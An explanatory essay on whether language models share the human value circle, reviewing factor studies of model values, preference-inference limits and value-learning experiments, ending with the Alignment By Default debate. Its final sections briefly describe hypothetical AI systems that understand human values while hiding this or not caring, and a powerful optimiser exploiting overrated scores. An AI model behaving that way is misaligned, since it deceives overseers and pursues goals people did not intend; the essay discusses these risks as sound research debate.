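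Ye and colleagues created 693 simulated assistants as respondents by pairing each of 33 instruction-tuned models with each of 21 instructions. Each assistant answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. Another model scored how strongly the answers supported or opposed every value. The researchers then correlated the scores across the assistants and used principal component analysis to extract five factors. They dropped values that did not clearly belong to one factor, leaving 92.

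| Factor | Number of values | Values with the highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

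Loadings can be negative. On the risk-taking factor, challenge has a loading of 0.81 and stability −0.70. If this factor were the only link between the two values, their correlation would be the product of these loadings, −0.57. The alphas near the bottom of the table are lower mostly because those factors contain fewer values. With forty-three values, an average correlation of 0.34 gives an alpha of 0.96, while with four values, an average of 0.39 gives only 0.72.

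Ye and colleagues took the words behind these factors from models' own text, but most of the differences between respondents came from Schwartz's theory. Nineteen of the 21 instructions told the model to answer as an assistant that desires one of Schwartz's 19 values, in the same phrases that Rozen and colleagues used for value anchoring. Of the other two, one was to show concern for animals and one was the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." The factors therefore do not describe how chatbots differ by default.

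This may explain why the two largest factors look so familiar. Ye and colleagues also scored the assistants on Schwartz's ten original values. We can calculate each value's angle by using its correlations with social responsibility and risk-taking as coordinates.

| Value | Correlation with social responsibility | Correlation with risk-taking | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 8° |
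| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | 23° |
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | 85° |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | 86° |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 89° |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | 121° |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | 156° |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 261° |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 288° |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 292° |

This is nearly Schwartz's order, except that hedonism and achievement are swapped, and security comes after conformity and tradition instead of before them. Risk-taking is close to his axis from conservation to openness, and social responsibility more roughly matches his axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Some of the agreement is automatic, because stimulation, conformity and tradition are also among the 24 values in the risk-taking factor. Even so, these factors are weak evidence that models have an alien value system.

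Rationality is the best candidate for a new factor. Its highest correlation with any of the ten values is 0.47, with universalism, and none of the instructions called for objectivity or logic. Ye and colleagues link the factor to models being more rational than people in many situations. But a factor reflects differences between respondents, so this one shows that some assistants emphasise rationality more than others, not that all of them are highly rational.

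### Browne's test for a circle

Among the five factors, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another, and all three correlate negatively with risk-taking. To test whether the factors form a circle, Ye and colleagues used Browne's circular stochastic process model. It gives each variable an angle θ and predicts that variables i and j have the correlation

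zᵢ · zⱼ · (b₀ + b₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + b₂ cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ...).

The b's are never negative and add up to 1. The z's lie between 0 and 1 and allow for measurement error in each variable. The cosine model of the value circle is the special case in which b₁ and all the z's equal 1. If some respondents rate everything highly, b₀ rises.

The fitted circle puts social responsibility near rule-following and risk-taking opposite it. Ye and colleagues say this verifies a circular structure, but they report no measure of how well the model fits. Such a measure would mean little here, because five factors have only ten correlations and even the simplest version of the model with uneven spacing has ten adjustable numbers (five z's, four angles once the first is fixed, and one b). Three factors on one side and a fourth on the other would also fit a straight line. Schwartz's theory is easier to prove wrong,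 because it predicts the order of 19 values in advance.

### Stability and safety

Ye and colleagues report a stability of 0.87, which describes the models' priorities rather than the factors. They measured 17 models with the neutral instruction, once on ordinary questions about values and once on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The two sets of scores for the same model had an average correlation of 0.87. Testing whether the factors are stable would have required extracting them again from the second set of answers.

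Models with more consistent scores also did better on a safety benchmark, with a correlation of 0.73. This correlation depends entirely on the three least consistent models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, which also had the three lowest safety scores. Among the other 14 models, it is −0.03.

The five factors predicted which of two models was safer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Schwartz's four broad groups and 74 per cent for his ten values. These figures have margins of 9 to 16 points, so the advantage is uncertain. In a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether values group together as a theory specifies, the five factors scored 0.68 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's groups scored 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. The new factors had an advantage in this comparison because Ye and colleagues derived them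 from the other half of the same data.

### The words models list as their values

In an earlier study, *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), Biedma, Yi and colleagues asked more than 30 models to list words for their own values. Varying settings such as temperature gave them 525 model configurations. These produced 43,884 words, only 197 of them distinct. Factor analysis and clustering gave three dimensions, which the researchers call Competence (accuracy, efficiency), Character (empathy, kindness) and Integrity (fairness, transparency). They conclude that these dimensions, unlike Schwartz's values, do not inherently conflict.

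Biedma and colleagues grouped words that appeared in the same responses, so their method could hardly have revealed conflicts between values. A model can list both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them. When Ye and colleagues matched the words to Schwartz's ten values, the groupings mostly contradicted his circle, and only power and achievement appeared together as expected.

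Biedma and colleagues collected 11,652 words, 564 of them distinct, from 183 base-model respondents and found four dimensions that resemble Schwartz's four groups. They did not measure how closely these dimensions match human data. A base LLaMA model listed values including family, happiness, money, health and faith, while the chatbot Baichuan listed respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency. The chatbots' narrower vocabulary suggests that assistant training changes which values a model mentions. But a base model that continues the words "List your values:" is probably imitating lists that people have written.

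### 106 models among human survey respondents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people using 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model every question in 625 invented situations that differed in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the models' and people's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

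The models did not cover the range of human values. Most differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. About half of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail also varied less across the 625 situations than people vary within any country, although variation across situations is not equivalent to variation between people.

This gap is mainly a difference in priorities. Differences in average scores make up about 92 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' squared distance, and differences in how the scores vary and correlate make up the rest. Average scores have no effect on the value circle, so the models could be far from every country by this measure and still have learned how human values are related.

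The scores are also doubtful. Five language models labelled each survey question with the values it measures, and all five labelled a question about the importance of friends with stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of the circle. In the resulting human averages, power ranks second of the ten values, but it usually ranks near the bottom when people answer Schwartz's own questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human surveys may miss values specific to models, and propose looking for these in the models' internal representations.

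### Unlearned structure or different variation

If models do have different value factors from people, they may have failed to learn how human values are related. Or they may have learned this, but assistant training may have made them so similar on the human factors that they now differ mainly in other ways.

The cosine model shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose every assistant follows the circle perfectly, but training has pointed them all in nearly the same direction, with a standard deviation of s between them. Suppose they also differ in an unrelated habit, such as caution, with a standard deviation of t, and that caution affects the score for value i by an amount wᵢ. If we measure angles from the shared direction, the covariance between two values is approximately

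s² sin θᵢ sin θⱼ + t² wᵢ wⱼ.

If s is 0.1 (about 6 degrees) and t is 0.5, t² is 25 times s², so the main factor would be caution, even though every assistant represented the circle correctly.

Comparing chatbots that answer as themselves therefore cannot settle the question. A better test would take one base model and its instruction-tuned version, have both answer as the same large and varied set of people, and extract factors from each. The two explanations predict different results:

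| Respondents | If the model never learned the human structure | If assistant training only changed how models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model answering as many people | No human factors | Human factors |
| Tuned version answering as the same people | No human factors | Human factors |
| Tuned models answering as themselves | Other factors | Other factors |

If the human factors appeared in the base model but not in the tuned version, tuning would have damaged the structure itself. This is plausible because the tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B has weaker value geometry than the base model.

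No one has run the whole test for values, but the existing evidence favours the second explanation. Rozen and colleagues obtained the human circle from tuned models by having them answer as different people. In a similar study of personality, *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people, and the models predicted well how those people answered nine other psychological scales. Zhang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made models' answers more uniform and shifted their average in a direction that depended on the model family.

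The closest existing comparison of base and tuned models concerns behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) uses prompts, examples and further training to create 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, and extracts factors from their behavioural traits. The same three factors appeared in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Tucker's phi was at least 0.92 for every factor, while only 5 per cent of random data sets exceeded 0.58. At least for these traits, instruction tuning did not change which ones vary together.

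To repeat this for values, researchers would need words and respondents that are not based on Schwartz's categories. The words could come from Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who identified 3,307 distinct values in an AI model's responses to real users and 2,483 in the users' messages. The respondents could be defined by descriptions of real people instead of instructions that name a value. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* also suggests testing open models with saved copies from different stages of training, which could show when the factors change.

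## What a matching structure leaves undetermined

Even if a language model's map of values matched the human one perfectly, the map alone would not show which point stands for which value, how much each value matters to a particular person, or what that value requires in a particular situation. Whether the model would act on the map is a separate question.

### Which point is which value

If the ten original values were evenly spaced around a circle and their names removed, someone who knew only how far apart each pair should be could put the names back in 10 × 2 = 20 ways. The first name could go on any of the ten points and its neighbour on either side of it, and the distances would then determine the rest. For n evenly spaced points, there are 2n ways. Each is a rotation or reflection of the correct placement and leaves every distance unchanged.

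Some of the wrong placements would be disastrous. Borg and Bardi give the order of values around a circle as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Flipping the circle about the line through stimulation and conformity swaps power with benevolence, achievement with universalism, hedonism with self-direction, and security with tradition. An AI system that relied on the flipped map would help people gain power when they wanted to help others.

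The distances still rule out all but 20 of the 3,628,800 ways to place ten names around the circle. Knowing where one name goes leaves two placements, and knowing a second leaves only one, unless the second is directly opposite the first. With 19 values, no two are directly opposite, so any two names are enough to fix the placement.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical version of this problem in 1928, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds, or how things are related, and not what they are like. For Newman, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Four people who each know exactly two of the others have the same structure as the corners of a square joined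 by its sides. But any four objects have this structure under some relation, because we can list four suitable pairs and call them related. If we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we therefore know only how many objects the world contains.

The same objection applies to looking for the value circle in a model. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a researcher who could choose any measure of similarity could arrange ten value directions in Schwartz's order, or in any other. A circle is evidence about the model only if the researcher fixes the measure beforehand. Newman similarly concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of the relation behind the structure. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes a reading of the objection in which we know only the number of objects from one in which we know how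 the objects are related but not which is which. A value map based on a fixed measure of similarity fits the second reading, so it doesn't determine which of the 20 placements is correct.

Philosophers have discussed a similar ambiguity in colour. Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person the sensation that a marigold produces in another, although both call violets blue and marigolds yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a version in which one person's sensations are half a turn around the hue circle from everyone else's. If the circle were perfectly regular, similarity judgements would not reveal the difference. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) proposes measuring such ambiguity by the set of rearrangements that leave a structure unchanged.

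Real colour space is irregular, however. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person with rotated sensations would judge the most vivid blues lighter than the most vivid yellows. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* uses such irregularities to eliminate the possible inversions. Red, yellow, green and blue each have a pure shade that does not look like a mixture. Four evenly spaced hues have eight rotations and reflections, but if warm colours must stay warm, the only change left is to swap red with yellow and green with blue. A further irregularity rules that out. The philosopher Ned Block replies that there could be creatures whose colour experience lacks these irregularities.

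The value circle may be closer to Block's case. In poorer countries it may be an ellipse, but an ellipse looks the same after half a turn, which exchanges every value with its opposite. The sizes of the groups do more to show which value is which. Apart from the values on the borders, Schwartz's refined list has three values each for openness and self-enhancement, and five each for conservation and self-transcendence. If the groups stood out clearly, the only wrong way to name them that fits these sizes would be to swap openness with self-enhancement and conservation with self-transcendence. But unlike the lightness of yellow, these sizes depend on how finely psychologists chose to divide the list.

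A better reply is that the use of words fixes the labels. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* notes that people establish colour labels by referring to outside events, such as light of a particular wavelength. Value words have no single physical cause, but people largely agree on which acts they describe. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues gave 677 students in Brazil and Britain concrete examples, such as saving water, and asked which of six values each promoted. Students chose the expected value clearly more often than any other for 94 of 138 examples in Brazil and 110 of 137 in Britain.

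Labelling the values is the easiest part of the problem, because a language model has read many descriptions of such acts alongside the words for the values, and two correct labels are enough to determine the rest. Kawakita and colleagues withheld the colour labels to make their test harder, but a working system would have no reason to do without labels.

### Opposite priorities on the same map

Knowing where every value lies does not show which ones a person cares about. Take the priest and the stockbroker again, and place four values at the same angles as in the earlier example. Suppose that the priest leans towards φ = 190° and the stockbroker towards the opposite point, φ = 10°. Suppose also that each has an average rating of 4 on the questionnaire's six-point scale and rates the value at angle θ as

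4 + 2 cos(θ − φ).

| Value | Angle | Priest's rating | Stockbroker's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0° | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Power-dominance | 60° | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Tradition | 150° | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Universalism-concern | 250° | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The same angles produce both sets of ratings, so the map fits both people perfectly. Their centred ratings differ only in sign, so both sets also affect the correlations in the same way.

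Learning one of a person's ratings may not be enough either, because two people can be equally concerned about justice and have opposite attitudes to tradition. Someone who rates universalism-concern 5.0 might lean towards 190°, like the priest, or towards 310°. In the second case, the same formula gives ratings of 2.1 for tradition and 5.3 for stimulation.

Large surveys show the same separation between structure and priorities. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann (2017) divided Europeans aged 15 and over into six age groups and mapped the values of each group. The coordinates of each map correlated at 0.966 or more with those of the map for the whole sample. Yet older people gave more weight to tradition (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and less to stimulation (−0.33). These differences may reflect generation rather than ageing, since the survey didn't follow the same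 people over time.

When Borg and colleagues placed people and values on one map, the values that people considered important tended to sit closer together. A map made from real data may therefore give a slight indication of a group's priorities, although an exact circle would not.

### How much of one value to give up for another

Even a full set of ratings does not determine what a person would choose, because most actions affect several values (Schwartz, 2022). The priest rates tradition slightly above equality, but his ratings don't show whether he would change an ancient rite so that women could lead it. The circle is even less informative, because it comes from correlations, which stay the same if we double everyone's centred scores for one value.

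Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, studied trade-offs directly. They described a country that is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing civilians. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing. Each civilian killed saves about 1.5 soldiers, and killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, the available options satisfy

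s = 6 − 1.5c.

To see what a trade-off rate adds, suppose a person prefers the option that maximizes w log c + (1 − w) log s, where w is the weight on civilians. The best option then spares 4w million civilians and saves 6(1 − w) million soldiers. A person with w = 0.5 would spare 2 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, while a person with w = 0.75 would spare 3 million civilians and save 1.5 million soldiers.

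The number of soldiers' lives that would make up for one more civilian death is w/(1 − w) × s/c. If c = 2 and s = 3, this is 1.5 for the first person and 4.5 for the second. The circle cannot represent this threefold disagreement, because sparing civilians and saving soldiers both express concern for other people's lives.

Guzmán and colleagues varied the numbers across 21 scenarios. Many participants chose compromises, and their judgements were consistent enough to have come from weighing the two goals against each other. Researchers can therefore measure trade-off rates, but only by asking people about trade-offs. The rates also depend on the situation, so a single number for each pair of values would not be enough. Guzmán and colleagues suggest, for example, that the civilians' lives would probably count for less if the civilians had supported the war.

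### What counts as fairness or harm

People who give a value the same weight can disagree about what it requires. Suppose three sisters inherit their mother's house. One wants equal shares, another thinks the poorest sister should get the most, and the third thinks whoever looked after their mother has earned more. All three appeal to fairness, and all three could give universalism-concern the same rating.

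Such differences can occur between countries. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but supported gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more. In Turkey the relationship was slightly negative, so a system that inferred one from the other would tend to be wrong there.

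In one study, people sometimes linked the same behaviour to opposing values. When asked what "living your own life and not following the crowd" promotes, 84 per cent of the Brazilian students chose self-discipline and 83 per cent of the British students chose freedom. Schwartz's theory classes self-discipline under conformity and freedom under self-direction, which is on the other side of the theory's circle of values. But only five of the 138 examples showed differences this large.

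The examples people think of for themselves are harder to predict. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 students in Brazil, India and Britain for situations in which each of 23 values mattered. It was rare for at least half the students in a country to mention the same thing. This happened seven times in Brazil, seven times in Britain and never in India, where the answers were harder to interpret. A system told only to "be fair" may therefore recognise that several actions would be fair without knowing which one the user has in mind.

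The same is true of harm. One family may think it cruel to tell an elderly father that he is dying, and another may think it cruel to hide it from him. Both may care equally about his welfare.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

The circle does not supply a person's priorities, but a system could try to infer them from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the system knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's errors. Any pair for which p(R) equals the observed behaviour could explain it, and every reward function has some planner that fits.

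For example, there are several ways to explain why a woman turned down a promotion to stay near her ageing parents:

| What she wants | How she acts |
|---|---|
| To be near her parents | Sensibly, with occasional mistakes |
| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Nothing | In a fixed way, whatever she wants |
| To be far from her parents | In the way that best defeats her own aims |

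The last explanation reverses the sign of both the reward function and the planner's treatment of it, so the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs adds very little to the program, so the absurd explanation in the last row is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanations in the middle rows are probably simpler still, because they don't have to account for the details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

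Knowing how a person reasons could help identify what they want. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win and have concluded that Bob probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. An observer could tell which is true from her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step meant.

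A known value structure narrows the possibilities somewhat. If people's priorities must follow a cosine around the circle, we can exclude most reward functions that merely approve of whatever a person does. We cannot exclude the reversed explanation, however, because

−cos(θ − φ) = cos(θ − φ − 180°).

Reversing all of a person's priorities moves that person to the opposite point on the circle. The priest's behaviour could therefore come from a priest who pursues his values sensibly or from someone with the stockbroker's values who always acts against them. Every direction in between is also possible unless we restrict the planner.

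A better reason to reject the reversed explanation is that few people rank power at the top and benevolence at the bottom. But anyone who relies on surveys of priorities already assumes that people's answers reflect what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

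Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that when several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, a system should choose the option whose worst outcome across those functions is best. Suppose the evidence fits both the priest and the stockbroker, and an action advances tradition at the expense of stimulation. The priest's centred ratings are +1.5 for tradition and −2.0 for stimulation, and the stockbroker's are −1.5 and +2.0. With these ratings as weights, the action gains 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 for the priest and loses 3.5 for the stockbroker. A system following this rule would therefore do nothing until it had learned more.

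Beliefs also make it harder to infer values from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, choices do not uniquely determine a person's rewards, beliefs and concern for the future. A man who saves little may love luxury, expect to die young or care little about what happens to him later.

Experiments can reveal some mistaken beliefs. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse people who learn from distorted impressions of how their choices turned out. Suppose a diner recognises every good meal at a restaurant but mistakes half the bad ones for good. If 40 per cent of the meals are good, the diner will perceive 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, or 70 per cent, as good. The diner will then choose restaurants as an unbiased person would if 70 per cent of the meals there were good, so nobody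 could detect the bias from these choices alone.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can identify confirmation bias by intervening. People with this bias discount bad results more when they already expect good ones. If the observer arranged for a restaurant to serve bad meals for long enough, an unbiased diner would almost certainly stop going, whereas a diner with strong confirmation bias would probably keep returning. Few people would want an assistant to test them this way. The test also assumes that the diner wants good meals, so it can separate a mistake from a preference only because part of the preference is already known.

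### Whether the structure shows which values are right

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot infer how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption. Hume's problem would remain even if a system knew exactly what everybody wanted, because people can want the wrong things.

The value circle would look the same if everyone's priorities were reversed, so it gives no reason to prefer our priorities to the reversed ones.

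The origins of the values don't justify them on their own either. Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky trace values to people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the welfare and survival of groups, according to Borg, Hertel and Hermann. If so, completely ignoring any of the values would probably do some harm. But to conclude that the values are right, we would also have to assume that whatever meets these needs is good, and conformity can help an unjust society survive as well as a just one.

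Even if nearly everyone puts obedience above freedom, we can still ask whether they should. Colour differs in this important respect, because if nearly everyone with typical vision sees orange as more like red than like blue, there is no further question of whether it really looks that way to them.

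## What a matching structure could contribute to value learning

An AI system that represents how actions or values resemble one another could learn what a person wants from fewer examples, and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that gets a small penalty for stealing sweets. If the robot groups actions as people do, it should then avoid related acts it has never tried, including much worse ones.

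### Learning what people consider moral

Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as paying for a cup of coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

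The learner then played a simple game for 1,000 steps. At each step it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating as a reward, with a little random noise. It began without any ratings but had a fixed matrix of similarities, which it used to predict the ratings of actions it had not tried. While learning, it could choose from only 25 of the 50 actions. It then played again with the other 25, without further learning. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if its rating was below 50.

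They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the similarity matrices from 20 language models, including four versions of GPT, with the human one. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest. Every learner used the same algorithm, kernel regression, so only the similarities differed. The table shows how a model's RSA score correlated with the learner's results for five of the ten qualities people rated.

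| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarities clearly helped with new actions, except when the learner had to predict how difficult an action was. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty depends too much on the individual.

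The effect on safety during learning was mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that the additional bad actions had ratings just below 50, and that these learners chose far fewer very bad actions. That is reassuring, but it also means that the number of bad actions was a poor main measure of safety.

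They report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all these correlations. But with only 20 language models, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.13 more than half the time, so they presumably counted each model's 100 repeats separately. Repeats make each model's result more precise but don't show that the trend would hold for other models. The correlation of 0.63 is more reliable, since chance would produce one that strong among 20 models only about three times in a thousand.

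Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented ratings and three learning algorithms (kernel regression, support vector regression and Gaussian process regression). All three algorithms received less reward and chose more bad actions as the similarity matrix was increasingly corrupted. This was almost inevitable, because the uncorrupted matrix had been calculated from the ratings that the learner was supposed to discover. The more useful finding is that learners with a badly corrupted matrix did worse than a standard method that used no similarities.

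### How similarities become predictions

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings the learner has already seen. Wynn and colleagues work through a case with two rated actions and one new one. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two ratings, measured from a neutral point, d the similarity between those two actions, and c the similarity of the new action to each of them. The predicted rating is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

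Suppose stealing from the shopkeeper scores −40, refusing to pay the taxi driver scores −30, and their similarity d is 0.4. The new action is leaving a restaurant without paying. If its similarity c to each of the other two is 0.7, the learner predicts −35 and avoids it. If the learner's matrix gives c as only 0.1, it predicts −5 and treats the action as almost harmless.

Errors in d matter less than errors in c. Raising d from 0.4 to 0.7 moves the prediction only from −35 to −29, whereas lowering c by the same amount moves it to −20. The experiment with human ratings showed the same pattern. For morality, a model's reward on new actions correlated at 0.77 with its accuracy about the similarities between old and new actions, and at 0.50 with its accuracy about the similarities among old actions.

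All this assumes that similar actions deserve similar ratings. The 50 descriptions include refusing to buy a winter jacket because it has no hood, and refusing to give your brother a birthday present because he ate the last candy bar. An embedding that mostly reflects their shared wording would place these two close together, so a model that learned people's disapproval of the second would predict disapproval of the first too.

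Even the human similarity matrix worked much better for some qualities than for others. When choosing among new actions, the learner that used it made 3 bad choices in 1,000 for fairness but 410 in 1,000 for compassion. This may be because fewer of the actions were compassionate. The ratings may also have contributed, because people gave only one overall similarity rating for each pair, and two actions can be alike in fairness but very different in compassion.

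As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the human similarities with similarities in description length. The learner then made 594 bad choices in 1,000 while learning morality, compared with 38 when it used the human similarities. When the reward was length itself, the learner did better during learning with the length similarities than with the human ones. Human-like similarities are therefore useful for learning human judgements, but not for every task.

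Chatbots hardly needed a matching structure to do well. Wynn and colleagues had nine of them play the game directly, with a list of the rewards so far in the prompt. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and RSA scores correlated with the number of immoral choices at only −0.16. The chatbots had evidently learned in training which of these actions most people approve of. But they cannot have learned there how a particular user differs from most people. This experiment doesn't test learning about such differences, because the rewards were averages over 20 people.

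### Extending a few ratings around the value circle

The value circle describes how individuals differ, so it could help with exactly this. On a perfect circle, a person's centred rating of the value at angle θ is

a cos θ + b sin θ,

where a and b are two numbers that describe the person. Two ratings are enough to find both, unless the values are directly opposite each other. Take the priest, whose centred ratings are 1.53 for tradition (150°) and 1.00 for universalism-concern (250°). Solving the two equations gives a = −1.97 and b = −0.35. The formula then predicts −1.97 for stimulation and −1.29 for power-dominance, which are the priest's actual ratings.

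Real people's ratings fit the circle less neatly. Suppose only half the variation in each rating comes from a person's position on the circle, and the rest is specific to that value or random error. With 19 evenly spaced values, we can then calculate how much of the variation in one rating the others would explain.

| Ratings the system already has | Share of the variation in another rating that they explain |
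|---|---|
| One | 12% on average (almost none for values about a quarter-turn away, 24% for those nearly opposite) |
| Two, about a quarter-turn apart | 25% |
| All 18 others | 45% |

Two well-chosen ratings therefore explain more than half as much of the variation as eighteen do. But no number of other ratings could explain more than 50 per cent of the variation, so the system would still have to ask about any value that matters for the decision. The assumption that half the variation comes from the circle is invented, and all these figures would be lower if the share were smaller.

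A single choice says less than a rating. The woman who turned down a promotion may simply have disliked the new job.

The circle can also mislead if it comes from the wrong population. A system built to treat openness to change and self-enhancement as conflicting, which is true in France but not in Slovakia, would at first misjudge the ambition of a Slovak woman who loves novelty. A system with no prior assumptions about how values relate might serve her better, as in the simulations with the badly spoiled matrix. The usual remedy is to treat the circle as a starting guess and give it less weight as the person's answers accumulate.

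Researchers could easily test how much the circle helps. They could take people from several countries, give a system two or three of each person's PVQ-RR scores, and measure how well it predicts the rest with and without the circle. They wouldn't need a language model that had recovered the circle, because they could use the human correlations from Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey. A model's own structure would be more useful where no such survey exists, as with the thousands of more specific values that come up in conversations with chatbots.

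### Pointing a model at values it already represents

A more ambitious hope is that a language model has already learned what people value, so developers only need to get it to act on this knowledge. John Wentworth makes this case in *Alignment By Default*. His argument depends on *natural abstractions*, which are summaries of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. For example, to predict traffic on the other side of town, we need to know that a bridge is closed but not where each of its bolts is. No system can keep track of every detail, so Wentworth expects systems that predict the world well to learn many of the same summaries.

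If human values are one of these summaries, a model that predicts what people do will represent them. Training it on people's judgements could then lead it to use that representation, because that would be simpler than learning all the judgements from scratch. Wentworth gave this only about a 10 per cent chance of happening without special effort. He now thinks the things people care about are natural abstractions, but is undecided about "human values" as a whole. On this narrower view, a model would represent concepts such as friendship and health, but not necessarily how people weigh one against the other.

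*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) reports that a single component of an OpenAI embedding model predicted people's judgements of wellbeing with 73.7 per cent accuracy. BERT-large, an older model, reached 74.6 per cent after training on the whole set of such judgements. Both models are now far out of date. Later work on emotion also makes the result less surprising, because pleasantness was among the easiest qualities to find in hidden states. A single component can only rank situations from worse to better, so it cannot show that a quiet evening is good for one person because it is safe and bad for another because it is dull.

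Matthew Barnett made a related argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a response to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated the danger with a story about a genie. You want your mother out of a burning building and ask the genie to move her further from its centre, and it does so by throwing her out. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean.

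Barnett distinguishes three things that an AI system might do:

- understand human values, perhaps without letting anyone see that it does
- give people usable judgements of which outcomes are good and bad
- care about bringing the good outcomes about.

He argues that GPT-4 came close to an average person on the second, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. He makes no claim about the third.

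### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The MIRI researchers reply that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values, rather than to understand them. One of their comparisons is that people understand that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Knowing where the desire came from didn't make reproduction their goal. Similarly, a con artist may know better than anyone what a lonely widower wants, and use that knowledge to rob him.

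In experiments on the value circle, the same model can convincingly play people with opposite priorities, which fits this reply. Barnett could accept all of this. He argues that MIRI described two hard problems, specifying the right goal and getting a system to pursue it, and that the first now looks easier.

Critics also doubt that the first problem is solved. A model's judgements only approximate what people value, and a powerful system that searched for the outcome with the highest score might find one that the model had scored far too high. Barnett answers that judgements about as good as a person's should be enough, and that the early essays set no higher standard.

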